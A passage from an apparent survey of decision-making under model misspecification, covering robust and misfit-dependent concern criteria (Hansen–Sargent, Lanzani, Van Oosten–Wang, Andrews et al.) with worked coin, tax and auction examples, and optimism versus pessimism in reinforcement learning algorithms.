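A natural way to combine them is to give each structured model a weight *μ*(*q*) and apply the formula of Hansen and Sargent's robust learner. In this formula, *θ*₁ penalizes errors in each model's predictions and *θ*₂ penalizes errors in the weights. As *θ*₂ falls towards zero, the result approaches the lowest *V*_q(*a*), which is the 2025 criterion. If *θ*₂ is infinite, the result is the average of the *V*_q(*a*) weighted by *μ*(*q*), which Lanzani uses to study learning. If *θ*₁ is also infinite, the agent is a trusting Bayesian.

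With equal weights on the 0.40 and 0.45 coins, an agent that takes the plain average bets on tails until *θ*₁ falls to about 3.30. This is between 2.47, the switching point for the 0.40 model alone, and 4.98, where the cautious agent stops betting on tails.

A Bayesian's weight on a model is usually the probability that the model is true, but this agent suspects that none of the models is. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest instead reading *μ*(*q*) as the probability that *q* is the best approximation to the truth. Barring ties, exactly one model on the list is the best approximation, so the weights can still sum to one. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, for example, the best approximation is the 0.45 coin.

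### When averaging rewards ambiguity

Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, find a flaw in the plain average. They study a version with an entropy limit instead of a penalty, and prove that spreading the weights more widely around the same average model never lowers the value this version assigns to an action. An agent who uses it therefore tends to like ambiguity.

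The penalty version has the same flaw. With equal weights on the 0.9 and 0.4 coins and *θ*₁ = 5, the robust learner's plain average for a bet on heads is 0.23, while it values the same bet on a single 0.65 coin at 0.21. The learner dislikes unpredictable tosses within each model, and a 0.9 coin is more predictable than a 0.65 coin, but the plain average ignores the uncertainty about which coin it is. The ambiguous bet loses its advantage only when *θ*₂ is no higher than *θ*₁, so an agent who averages has to doubt its weights at least as much as its models' predictions to avoid being attracted to ambiguity.

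Averaging causes even more trouble when the agent cares about something other than expected payoff. Bank regulators use *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose a bank gives equal weight to two models, one in which it is certain to lose 100 and one in which it loses nothing. The expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases is 100 in the first model and 0 in the second, so the average is 50. But the bank faces an even chance of losing 100, so its average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 100.

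Van Oosten and Wang avoid averaging the models' separate results. For the 0.40 and 0.45 coins, one version of their method works as follows:

1. Start with the weights, here one half each, and let an adversary multiply any model's weight by up to 1/(1 − *β*), where *β* measures dislike of ambiguity. With *β* = 0.2, neither weight can exceed 0.625.
2. Average the models under every permitted set of weights. The chance of heads then ranges from 0.419 to 0.431.
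3. Let the adversary also choose any distribution within a relative entropy *ε* of one of these averages, where *ε* measures fear of misspecification.
4. Value the action by its worst result, using expected payoff, expected shortfall or another measure.

Without the third step, a bet on tails is worth 0.14. The agent refuses it once *ε* exceeds about 0.0095.

The method thus separates three things that the 2025 criterion partly merges: the weights describe how much ambiguity there is, *β* how much the agent dislikes it, and *ε* how much it fears that all its models are wrong. As the tosses accumulate, the weights concentrate on the best-fitting model and the range in the second step shrinks to a point, while *ε* stays the same. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the agent ends up with the 0.45 model. Van Oosten and Wang show that if *ε* is at least the relative entropy from the truth to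 that model, here 0.045, the agent will not overvalue any action in the long run. But to set *ε* this way, the agent would have to know how wrong its best model is.

### Telling the layers apart in people's choices

Under the 2025 criterion, all agents are equally averse to ambiguity. If two agents with the same models and the same utility function choose differently, one must fear misspecification more. Whether people treat the two doubts differently is an empirical question. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite an experiment by Aydogan, Berger, Bosetti and Liu (*Three layers of uncertainty*, 2023) as showing that misspecification matters for decisions.

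Under the theory, prices for bets could reveal each doubt. Suppose people with linear utility can bet 1 on tails with three coins. The figures are illustrative calculations, not results from the experiment.

| What the person knows about the chance of heads | Value of the bet | Who values it this way |
|---|---|---|
| It is 0.425 | 0.15 | Anyone who trusts the stated chance |
| It is 0.40 or 0.45, with equal weights | 0.15 | A trusting Bayesian |
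| It is 0.40 or 0.45, with equal weights | 0.10 | A maxmin agent |
| It is probably 0.40 or 0.45 but may be neither | 0.05 | An agent using the 2025 criterion with *θ* = 10 |

The drop from 0.15 to 0.10 measures aversion to ambiguity, and the drop from 0.10 to 0.05 measures fear of misspecification. An experimenter who offered only the first and last coins would see a single drop of 0.10 and couldn't tell how much of it came from each attitude.

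### Estimating with a model that may be wrong

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) applies these criteria to statisticians, who choose an estimate instead of a bet. In its running example, two teams run a randomised trial of a treatment. The researcher's model assumes that both teams followed the protocol, and under that model the most precise estimate pools all the data. But the researcher trusts the second team less, since it may have measured outcomes differently or departed from the random assignment.

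The researcher judges an estimator by its worst expected squared error. The adversary chooses both the true effect and the distribution of the data, and incurs a penalty of *θ* per unit of relative entropy between that distribution and the one the model predicts. Andrews and colleagues add the *constrained multiplier criterion*, which lets the researcher express partial trust in the model. It limits the adversary to distributions that preserve the features the researcher trusts, such as the averages in the first team's data.

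If the researcher trusts no feature in particular, the best estimator in large samples is the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate, which here pools both teams. The multiplier criterion is equivalent to trusting the model but replacing each loss *L* with exp(*L*/*θ*). The new loss still penalizes errors equally in both directions, and the maximum likelihood estimate is best in large samples for any such loss. The researcher's doubt therefore raises the error they fear without changing which estimator is best. Andrews and colleagues report that Adusumilli (2026) independently found the same for problems without trusted features.

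Trusting only the first team's averages doesn't change the answer, because the adversary can still make that team's observations depend on one another, so their average varies more from sample to sample than the model predicts. If the researcher also trusts the variances, the best estimator starts from the pooled estimate and adjusts it according to how far the first team's data differ from it. Many economists specify a full model and then estimate it only from the features they trust. According to Andrews and colleagues, this wastes information unless the researcher is extremely averse to misspecification.

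The result holds mainly for small errors. Andrews and colleagues keep *θ* fixed as the sample grows, but relative entropy adds up over observations. If the true chance of heads is 0.6 and the model's is 0.45, the relative entropy is 0.045 for one toss and 4.5 for a hundred. The penalty for an error of a given size therefore rises with the sample, and in large samples the adversary is limited to errors that shrink as the sample grows. The coin bettor's error doesn't shrink, so this result doesn't justify the bettor's reliance on the best-fitting model.

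The researcher also has to choose *θ*. Andrews and colleagues looked for estimators that do reasonably well whatever its value, in a case where the estimate from the trusted features has twice the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate. One simple rule keeps the maximum likelihood estimate if the trusted estimate is within a threshold distance of it. If the gap is larger, the rule moves the maximum likelihood estimate towards the trusted one by the amount over the threshold. Its penalized risk is at most about 50% higher than that of the best estimator for the *θ* in question. Much more flexible rules did hardly any better.

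## Doubt that grows when the models fail to fit, 2022 to 2025

Someone who doubts their models also has to decide how much to doubt them. Setting the penalty *θ* by detection error probabilities takes into account the length of the record but not its contents. In an October 2022 draft, Lanzani proposed an agent whose concern 1/*θ* depends on how well its models have explained past data. *Econometrica* published the paper in 2025.

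### A concern tied to the record

The agent has a list *Q* of structured models. After each round, it updates the weights *w*(*q*) on the models by Bayes' rule and recalculates its concern. It then ranks actions by the average of their multiplier values *V*_q(*a*), weighted by *w*(*q*) and calculated with the current penalty *θ*ₜ.

The concern comes from a *log-likelihood ratio*, a standard statistical measure of fit. After *t* rounds with actions *a*ₛ and outcomes *y*ₛ, it is

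$$L_t = \ln \frac{\max_{p}\prod_{s} p(y_s|a_s)}{\max_{q \in Q}\prod_{s} q(y_s|a_s)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\theta_t} = \frac{L_t}{c\,t}.$$

The denominator is the highest probability that any model on the list gives to the whole record, and the numerator is the highest that any model gives, including the unstructured ones. If some model on the list fits the record as well as any model can, *L*ₜ is zero and the agent trusts its list. Dividing by *t* gives the average misfit per round. The agent chooses the constant *c*, and a smaller *c* makes it react more strongly to the same misfit.

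When a share *f* of the tosses so far are heads, the best-fitting of all possible coins has chance *f* of heads. The average misfit *L*ₜ/*t* is then the relative entropy from *f* to the better-fitting of the two candidates.

### The coin under growing doubt

The coin bettor considers the 0.9 and 0.4 coins and sees every toss, but the true chance of heads is 0.6. The bettor's beliefs settle on the 0.4 coin, as a trusting Bayesian's do, and the share of heads approaches 0.6. The bettor's concern therefore tends to 0.081/*c*.

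An agent that puts the nominal chance of heads at 0.4 stops betting on tails when its concern exceeds ln 1.5, or 0.405. Its concern tends to the relative entropy divided by *c*. The relative entropy is 0.2 × ln 1.5, or 0.081, so the agent stops if *c* is below 0.2. With *c* = 0.1, its concern tends to 0.81 (a *θ* of 1.23), and ten tosses with six heads are enough to stop it betting.

The agent then earns 0 a round instead of losing 0.2, but a bet on heads would earn 0.2. To calculate *L*ₜ, it must find the coin that best fits the record, which is the 0.6 coin. It would bet on heads if it believed in that coin, but it uses the coin only to measure how badly its own candidates fit. In other work that Lanzani discusses, such as a 2015 paper by In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa, agents test their model and replace it if it fails, but they trust whichever model they currently hold. Such an agent could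 start betting on heads if the 0.6 coin was among the replacements.

People may behave more like Lanzani's agent. He cites a 2022 experiment by Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel in which one group of participants tended to ignore base rates. After 200 rounds, their choices lay between the best response to their mistaken model and the best response to evenly spread outcomes, and they hadn't switched to the best response to the frequencies they had seen. This fits an agent who relies less on a model but doesn't drop it, although the experiment did not measure doubt.

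If the 0.4 coin is the true one, *L*ₜ doesn't grow with the number of tosses. It averages about one half, so the concern is roughly 0.5/(*ct*) and shrinks to zero. The agent loses nothing in the long run, but it can lose something early on, because small samples often look unlike the coin that produced them. With *c* = 0.1, the chance that it has given up the bet on tails is about a third after ten tosses and less than 1% after a hundred.

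The table extends the calculation to other true coins. The figures are new calculations for an agent that sees every toss.

| True chance of heads | Bet the best-fitting model recommends | True average payoff of that bet | Agent gives it up if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Tails | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | Tails | 0.2 | Never |
| 0.45 | Tails | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | Tails | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | Heads | 0.4 | 0.07 |

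An agent with *c* = 0.1 avoids the losing bet when the true chance of heads is 0.6 and keeps the good bets at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. But it also gives up the bet on tails when the chance of heads is 0.2, forgoing 0.6 a round. The log-likelihood ratio measures only how far the model is from the data, so extra tails count against the model as much as extra heads. Any *c* low enough to protect this agent from the 0.6 coin also makes it give up the winning bet on the 0.2 coin.

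### Safety and consistency

Lanzani judges rules for setting the concern by two properties. Both are about the long-run average payoff and allow a small shortfall *ε*.

- *Safety:* whatever the truth is, the agent earns at least as much as it could guarantee itself against every possible outcome, less *ε*. For the coin, the guaranteed payoff is 0, from staying out.
- *Consistency under correct specification:* if some model on the list is close enough to the truth, the agent earns at least as much as the best action would, less *ε*.

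A trusting Bayesian isn't safe, since it loses 0.2 a round on the 0.6 coin. An agent with a fixed concern can't have both properties. Its beliefs settle on the 0.4 coin whether the true chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, so with a fixed *θ* it makes the same choice in both cases. Betting on tails loses 0.2 a round when the truth is 0.6, and staying out forgoes 0.2 a round when the truth is 0.4. Lanzani's agent uses the only difference between the two cases, which is how well the 0.4 coin fits the tosses.

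The multiplier criterion guarantees the agent an expected payoff of at least *V*_q(*a*) − *θ*R(p‖q) from action *a*, where *p* is the true distribution and *q* is the best-fitting model. Once the agent has settled on *a*, its concern is R(p‖q)/*c*, so *θ* is *c*/R(p‖q). Since *θ* falls as the fit worsens, *θ*R(p‖q) equals *c* however wrong the model is. Because the agent prefers *a* to the safe action, *V*_q(*a*) is at least the safe payoff. The agent's expected payoff is therefore at least the safe payoff minus *c*.

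This also means that *c* is the most, in payoff per round, by which the agent can fall short of what it could have had for certain. The bet on tails loses 0.2 a round, so the agent tolerates it only if *c* is at least 0.2. If the stakes were ten times larger, the same caution would require a *c* ten times larger. Lanzani therefore proves that a suitable *c* exists for each decision problem and doesn't claim that one value suits them all.

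Consistency follows from the same formula. If a model on the list is close to the truth, the misfit is small, the concern is small compared with 1/*c*, and the agent acts almost like a trusting Bayesian with a nearly correct model. A lower *c* gives more safety, but the agent then relies only on models closer to the truth.

### Lenient, demanding and in between

Lanzani also studies agents who judge their models by other standards. A *lenient* agent's concern becomes negligible compared with the average misfit, so the agent attributes too much of the unexplained evidence to chance. A *demanding* agent attributes too little to chance, for example by setting its concern to *L*ₜ/√*t*. Lanzani links demanding agents to what Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the "law of small numbers", the mistaken belief that even a small sample should closely match the true frequencies.

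His theorem concerns agents who eventually settle on one action whose results none of their models predicts exactly:

- A lenient agent ends in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, just as a trusting Bayesian does.
- A demanding agent ends with a maxmin choice. Its worst case covers every distribution that its models don't rule out, which is far more than the models on its list.
- An agent who uses the average misfit ends in a *c-robust equilibrium*. Its action is the best under the averaged multiplier criterion, its weights are on the models that fit the results of that action best, and its concern is the remaining misfit divided by *c*.

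The coin separates all three. The table gives the long-run average payoff for two true coins.

| Agent | Rule for the concern | True chance 0.60 | True chance 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | *L*ₜ/*t*² | −0.2 (bets on tails) | 0.1 (bets on tails) |
| In between, *c* = 0.1 | *L*ₜ/(0.1*t*) | 0 (stays out) | 0.1 (bets on tails) |
| Demanding | *L*ₜ/√*t* | 0 (stays out) | 0 (stays out) |

The demanding agent gives up on the 0.60 coin after about 25 tosses and on the 0.45 coin after about 6,200. In the second case its model is off by only five percentage points and leads to the right bet. The average misfit is tiny, but the demanding agent's concern grows with √*t* and eventually passes any threshold.

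Lanzani uses the same two candidates to prove that rules at either extreme fail in some decision problems. With a tolerance of 0.05, a rule that is always more lenient than the average misfit fails safety on the 0.6 coin. A rule that is always more demanding fails consistency on a coin whose chance of heads is slightly above 0.9, because the agent ends up staying out when it could win slightly more than 0.8 a round. The result doesn't single out one formula, since a rule that stayed between half and twice the average misfit would be in neither group.

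An observer could in principle tell the types apart by showing each agent longer and longer records with the same share of heads. The agent in between would settle on a steady value for any given bet. The demanding agent would value risky bets less and less, and the lenient agent would come to value them as a trusting Bayesian does. Lanzani turns this test into axioms on choices.

### A worker who misreads the tax schedule

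In one of Lanzani's main applications, which he takes from Esponda and Pouzo, a worker faces a progressive income tax but believes it is flat. The average tax rate rises with income, so each extra pound is taxed more heavily than the average pound. The worker sees the average rate on their present income, assumes the next pound will be taxed at the same rate, and works too much.

Lanzani gives an example with two income levels:

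| Income | Average tax rate | Cost of effort | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The low income is better. But a worker who earns 2 pays half of it in tax and assumes that a lower income would also be taxed at half. They therefore expect a payoff of 0.50 from the low income and 0.60 from the high one, so they keep choosing the high income, which is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

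The tax bill also varies at random. The tax rate has a true variance of 1, but the worker's model puts it at 2. The relative entropy from the truth to the worker's best-fitting model is then

$$\ln\sqrt{2} + \tfrac14 - \tfrac12 \approx 0.097.$$

Random variation in the tax rate changes the tax bill more at a higher income. In the worker's model, the bill has a variance of 2 at the low income and 8 at the high one. With normal shocks, the multiplier criterion subtracts half the variance times the concern *k*, so the low income is worth 0.5 − *k* and the high income is worth 0.6 − 4*k*. The worker stops preferring the high income when *k* exceeds 1/30.

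Lanzani's footnote sets *c* at 10 and gives the resulting concern as approximately 1, but with *c* = 10 the concern is 0.097/10, or about 0.01, and the worker goes on earning too much. A concern of 1 requires *c* to be about 0.1. The high income stops being an equilibrium only if *c* is below about 2.9.

Even then, the worker may not settle on the low income. At an income of 1 they pay a quarter in tax, expect to pay a quarter of any higher income too, and so expect 1.1 from the high income. They stay at the low income only if *c* is below about 0.83. When *c* is between 0.83 and 2.9, neither income is an equilibrium, and the worker alternates. At *c* = 1 they earn the high income in about a fifth of all rounds.

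The worker's doubt in this example comes entirely from overestimating the random variation in their tax bill. A flat tax can match the average bill perfectly at any single income, so this overestimate accounts for the whole misfit of 0.097. If the worker had the variance right, their model would predict the distribution of their tax bills exactly. Their concern would fade to zero and they would overwork forever, in a self-confirming equilibrium. Doubt that responds to misfit can correct an error about actions the worker doesn't take only if another error makes the model fit the worker's data badly.

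Lanzani proves a more general version for an agent who believes the average return on an activity is constant, when it actually falls as the agent does more. In every Berk–Nash equilibrium the agent does too much, and in every c-robust equilibrium it does at most that much. The result also covers a firm that doesn't realise its own output lowers the price it can charge. The theorem gives no lower limit on the activity, however. A worker with *c* = 0.1 who could also choose not to work, for a payoff of 0, would sometimes do so, although the low income pays 0.75 on average.

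As evidence, Lanzani points to a 2020 paper on taxpayers by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky. About 40% of the people they studied held beliefs that matched the flat-tax mistake, but 20% fewer acted on it. Workers who partly distrust their own understanding of the tax code would behave this way. So would people who fully understand their beliefs but respond to them only weakly for some other reason, and the data fit both explanations.

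### A bidder who ignores a correlation

Doubt can also make a mistake worse. Lanzani considers a buyer who bids on an item without knowing its quality. The seller accepts if the bid covers what the item is worth to them. Sellers value good items more highly, so a higher bid tends to win a better item. The buyer treats the seller's valuation and the item's quality as unrelated, so they bid too little.

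The buyer's model can't explain why high valuations and high quality keep occurring together, so it never fits perfectly and the buyer always has some doubt. This doubt makes the buyer prefer the choice with the most certain result, which is a bid so low that no sale takes place. Lanzani shows that if a buyer who trusts the model would bid nothing, a buyer who doubts it will too.

To illustrate the harm, suppose the seller values the item at 1 or 4 with equal probability, and the buyer values it at 2 or 14 with equal probability. Nine times out of ten, both values are low or both are high. The buyer can bid 1 or 4 and learns both values afterwards.

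| Bid | What the buyer's model predicts | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A buyer who trusts the model bids 4, which is the right bid. The relative entropy from the truth to the buyer's model is 0.368, so a buyer with *c* = 1 has a concern of 0.368. In the buyer's model, a bid of 4 can lose 2, while a bid of 1 can never lose anything. With that concern, the buyer values the bid of 4 at −0.15 and the bid of 1 at 1.07, and so bids 1. This earns 2.9 less per round than bidding 4. The buyer makes the same choice for any *c* below about 3.7.

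The worker and the buyer both become more cautious, but the results differ because the worker had too much exposure to something they misunderstood and the buyer had too little. An agent can learn from the misfit that its model is wrong, but not in which direction to move.

### Actions that alternate

Some agents never settle on one action. Suppose the coin bettor sees a toss only in rounds when it bets. It comes to believe in the 0.4 coin and bets on tails, then stops betting when the misfit builds up. While it stays out, it sees no tosses, so *L*ₜ stays the same as *t* grows and the average misfit falls. Eventually the agent trusts its model enough to bet on tails again.

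In the long run the agent bets often enough to keep its concern at the switching point of 0.405. If it bets in a share *α* of rounds, its concern is 0.081*α*/*c*, and setting this equal to 0.405 gives *α* = 5*c*. With *c* = 0.1, it bets in half of all rounds and loses 0.1 a round on average, which is the shortfall *c* that the rule allows.

Lanzani calls such a pattern a *mixed c-robust equilibrium*. The shares of rounds spent on each action determine the best-fitting models and the concern, and given these, every action in the mix is equally good. He proves that at least one such equilibrium always exists, and that if the shares settle down, they settle on such an equilibrium. He argues that the agent has little reason to notice the cycle and break it, because it becomes nearly indifferent between the actions it alternates between, and because chance makes the timing of each switch hard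 to predict.

His main example is a central bank, adapted from the models that Sargent used to explain American inflation. The bank chooses between a conservative policy and an aggressive one with higher planned inflation. It knows how each policy affects average inflation and can estimate the effect on unemployment, but it doesn't realise that the aggressive policy also makes inflation less predictable.

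A bank that trusted its model would always choose the aggressive policy. For a bank with a low enough *c*, no single policy can last. Under the conservative policy, its model predicts the data well, so its doubt fades and the aggressive policy becomes attractive. Under the aggressive policy, inflation varies in ways the model can't explain, so its doubt grows and it returns to the conservative policy. The more that higher inflation actually lowers unemployment, the more time the bank spends on the aggressive policy, at least in the equilibria with the most and the least doubt.

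Sargent's bank also changed course repeatedly, but it did so because its estimates of the economy changed. Lanzani holds the bank's final beliefs fixed and lets only its trust in them change. Either kind of change can produce the same history of policy, so the cycles in American data are consistent with his account but aren't evidence for it over Sargent's. The example also doesn't show that alternating is wise. If the extra variation in inflation does more harm than the lower unemployment does good, the bank would do best to stay conservative, and its renewed confidence after each quiet spell is a mistake.

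### Untried actions

Doubt that fades during quiet periods also affects self-confirming errors. A trusting agent that can bet only on heads or stay out will bet if its weight on the 0.9 coin is above 0.2. At a weight of 0.25, a robust agent with a fixed concern may stay out for ever. Lanzani's agent may stay out for a while, but each round without a bet lowers its average misfit, and eventually its concern is small enough for it to bet.

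Lanzani proves in general that if an agent settles on an action whose results one of its models predicts exactly, and its concern that its models are wrong fades whenever the average misfit does, then that action is also a self-confirming equilibrium for a Bayesian who trusts its models. In the 2015 theorem, aversion to ambiguity could create new traps, but doubt tied to misfit creates no lasting ones because it fades once a model predicts the results exactly.

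It doesn't remove the old ones either. In an example of Lanzani's, an untried action costs 0.1 and then yields 1 or −1. The agent gives equal weight to two models, one in which the chance of getting 1 is 90% and one in which it is 10%. The action is worth −0.1 on average, so an agent who looks only at the current round never tries it, however concerned it is that its models are wrong. If the first model is true, the agent forgoes 0.7 on average every round, even though it considered the true model.

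Such cases limit the consistency result. Lanzani's July 2025 version proves it for problems in which the same single model fits best whatever the agent does. The coin problem meets this condition when the agent sees every toss, but problems in which some actions go untried usually don't. The journal version drops the condition and proves a weaker result. If a model on the list is close to the truth, the agent does almost as well as in the worst self-confirming equilibrium that a correctly specified trusting agent could reach. The payoff in that equilibrium may be far below that of the best action.

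### What the agent has to take for granted

Lanzani assumes that the probabilities of outcomes depend only on the current action and never change, and so does the agent. The log-likelihood ratio can't reveal a violation of this assumption, because the alternative models in the numerator share it. Suppose the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails and the agent's list contains a fair coin. The share of heads matches the model, so *L*ₜ stays near zero and the agent never doubts its list, even though it could win every round by betting on the opposite of the last toss. The persistent shocks that Hansen and Sargent's central bank feared violate the assumption in the same way.

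With many possible outcomes, the agent also needs to restrict the alternatives. If outcomes can take any value on a scale and the alternatives are unrestricted, a distribution that puts all its probability on the values already seen fits the record infinitely better than any smooth model, so the misfit is always infinite. Lanzani limits the alternatives to distributions that are smooth enough and requires them to include the true one. The July 2025 version requires only that they include a distribution that fits better than the agent's models whenever those models are wrong.

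The criterion takes a plain average over models, so it can favour ambiguous bets, the flaw Van Oosten and Wang found. This matters mainly early, because the weights usually concentrate on one model as data accumulate.

The largest simplification is that the agent looks only at the current round. An agent that planned ahead would have to allow for changes in its own concern, and it may not stick to its plans. Suppose an urn is equally likely to contain 70% or 30% black balls, and the rest are green. A correct guess about the next ball pays 1, and declining to guess pays 0.55 while still letting the agent see the ball. An agent that starts without doubts would like to watch one draw and then bet on the colour it saw, since that bet wins 58% of the time. But suppose it knows that a single black ball will raise its concern to 2. After seeing one, it would value the bet at only 0.37 and decline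 again. It can foresee this at the start but can prevent it only by binding itself to the plan. Lanzani reports that if agents of this type are patient enough, they lose almost nothing when one of their models is true, because they find it worthwhile to try the untried action.

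## Pessimism and optimism in reinforcement learning, 2002 to 2026

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards that follow its actions. It has to decide what to assume about unfamiliar options. Around 2002 computer scientists proved that agents learn efficiently if they assume the best about such options. Other researchers designed agents to assume the worst, because the model might be wrong or the agent couldn't run experiments. Recent algorithms try to combine the two approaches.

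The standard setting is a *Markov decision process*. In each round the agent is in some state *x*, such as a robot's position, and chooses an action *a*. It earns a reward *r*(*x*, *a*) and moves to a new state *x*′ with probability *p*(*x*′|*x*, *a*), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent wants the highest total reward, discounting each round by a factor *β*. If it knows *p*, it can calculate the value of each action in each state from

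$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \beta\, E_p[V(x')], \qquad V(x) = \max_a Q(x,a).$$

It starts with any guess for *V* and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. An agent that doesn't know *p* can compute an estimate, *p̂*, by counting how often each new state has followed each action.

### Three rules for the same uncertainty

The data are consistent with many models besides *p̂*. Let *P*(*x*, *a*) be the set of plausible distributions for the next state. An optimistic agent plans with the best of them:

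$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \beta \max_{p \in P(x,a)} E_p[V(x')].$$

UCRL2, the algorithm in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), builds its set of models from confidence intervals around the observed frequencies. It follows the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable model in the set, and recalculates whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles. Its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, is at most of order *DS*√(*mT*) after *T* rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *S* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. The diameter *D* is the average number of steps the agent needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per round tends to zero.

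A robust agent plans with the worst model in the set:

$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \beta \min_{p \in P(x,a)} E_p[V(x')].$$

Garud Iyengar published this rule in 2005, and so did Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Nilim and El Ghaoui were concerned that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly. In an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), they used relative entropy to bound the set of possible transition probabilities and showed that the robust calculation takes practically no more computing than the ordinary one. The adversary has a separate limit for each state and action, much as Epstein and Schneider proposed for each period. The agent can therefore work backwards, but it also has to guard against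 models in which the worst case occurs for every state and action at once.

An agent that learns only from existing records, such as hospital files or logs of human driving, uses a third rule. Computer scientists call this *offline* reinforcement learning. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty *b* that is large where the records are thin:

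$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \beta\, E_{\hat p}[V(x')] - b(x,a).$$

Many optimistic algorithms add *b* as a bonus instead of searching for the best model, and the offline rule subtracts it. For problems with finitely many states, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) sets *b* proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the action appears in the records for that state.

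*Conservative Q-learning*, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, reaches a similar result without counting. In its simplest form, it subtracts

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|x)}{d(a|x)} - 1\right)$$

from the estimated value, where *π* is the probability that the agent's policy takes the action, *d* is the action's share of the records for that state, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Actions that the agent favours but the records rarely contain lose the most.

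### A hundred tries against four

Suppose there is only one state and the agent chooses between two actions, A and B, each of which yields a reward of 1 or 0. It has tried A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and B four times, with an average of 0.75. Let the bonus be 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the agent has tried the action.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | 100 | 4 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.75 |
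| Bonus | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average plus bonus | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Average minus bonus | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The optimist picks B and the pessimist picks A. Conservative Q-learning also ranks A above B. With *α* = 0.02 and a policy that takes each action with equal probability, it assigns A a value of 0.61 and B a value of 0.51.

An agent that trusts the averages also picks B, but it is easily misled. If B's true mean is 0.50, four tries still yield at least three successes 31% of the time. With ten such actions, each tried four times, the chance that at least one averages 0.75 or more is 98%, so the agent would almost certainly pick a bad action because it had tried it so little. The agent selects actions using the same data that contain the errors, which Jin and colleagues call *spurious correlation*.

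Which rule is better depends on whether the agent can collect more data. Let *m*(*a*) be the true mean of action *a* and *m̂*(*a*) its observed average, and suppose the two differ by at most *b*(*a*) for every action. If *a*\* is the best action and the optimist chooses *o*, then

$$m(a^*) \le \hat m(a^*) + b(a^*) \le \hat m(o) + b(o) \le m(o) + 2b(o).$$

The optimist therefore loses at most twice the bonus of the action it takes. Each time it takes that action, the bonus shrinks. If the pessimist chooses *c*, the same steps with the signs reversed give

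$$m(c) \ge \hat m(c) - b(c) \ge \hat m(a^*) - b(a^*) \ge m(a^*) - 2b(a^*).$$

The pessimist loses at most twice the bonus of the best action. That bonus is small if the records contain enough examples of the action, however poorly they cover the rest. Jin and colleagues prove the equivalent for many rounds, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. They also show that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case with the same records.

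Suppose B's true mean is 0.50. An optimist that keeps learning tries B about 20 more times before B's upper value falls below 0.70. It returns to B occasionally as A's bonus shrinks, but stops after about 100 tries of B in all, having lost about 10. An optimist that must commit to one action based on the records chooses B and loses 0.1 in every round.

Now suppose B's true mean is 0.75. A pessimist that can experiment still picks A. Further tries raise A's lower value from 0.50 towards 0.60, while B's stays at 0.25 because the agent never tries it. The pessimist loses 0.15 every round and never updates its estimate of B. That estimate is correct in this example, but it would also go uncorrected if it were wrong. Battigalli and colleagues found that caution traps economic agents in the same way.

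An optimistic agent can get stuck too. With a bonus of 1/√*n*, a run of failures can push a good action's upper value below the other action's true mean, and the agent may then never try the good action again. The algorithm UCB1, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published in 2002, prevents this with a bonus of √(2 ln *t*/*n*), where *t* is the number of rounds so far. An action's bonus keeps growing while the agent doesn't choose it, so the agent always returns to it.

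### Errors that more data don't remove

A bonus of this kind measures how little data the agent has. It accounts for *estimation error*, the gap between the estimate and what the agent would learn from unlimited data, but not for misspecification, which more data can't remove.

The coin bettor that sees every toss and settles on a 0.4 chance of heads when the true chance is 0.6 shows the difference. Suppose it subtracts a penalty of 1/√*n* from the estimated payoff of each bet after *n* tosses. It doesn't bet for about 25 tosses, until the penalty falls below the 0.2 it expects to win by betting on tails. It then bets on tails from then on, losing on average. After 10,000 tosses the penalty is 0.01, but the estimated payoff is still wrong by 0.4.

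An agent that counted heads would avoid this error. But counting works only if the agent visits each state often. In large problems, agents therefore generalise between states with a linear formula or a neural network, which may be unable to represent the truth. Counts can also mislead if conditions change. Jin and colleagues assume that the records come from the same process in which the agent will act. A million records of driving on dry roads would reduce the penalty to 0.001, but they would contain no information about driving on ice.

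Zhu and Han simulated this kind of error. Their agent faced three states and two actions and chose among four models, each mixing the true transition probabilities with random noise. The noise made up 5% of the best model and 45% of the worst. After 1,500 rounds the agent chose the best model about 82% of the time, but the relative entropy from the truth to that model stayed near 0.012.

Robust Markov decision processes can protect against estimation error or misspecification, depending on the size of the set of transition probabilities they allow for. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) derives this set from past observations so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. Such a set shrinks as observations accumulate, so it covers only estimation error. A set of fixed size around the estimate *p̂* still allows for misspecification after any number of observations,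 but if the model is right, the agent keeps giving up reward for that protection.

### The cost in training data

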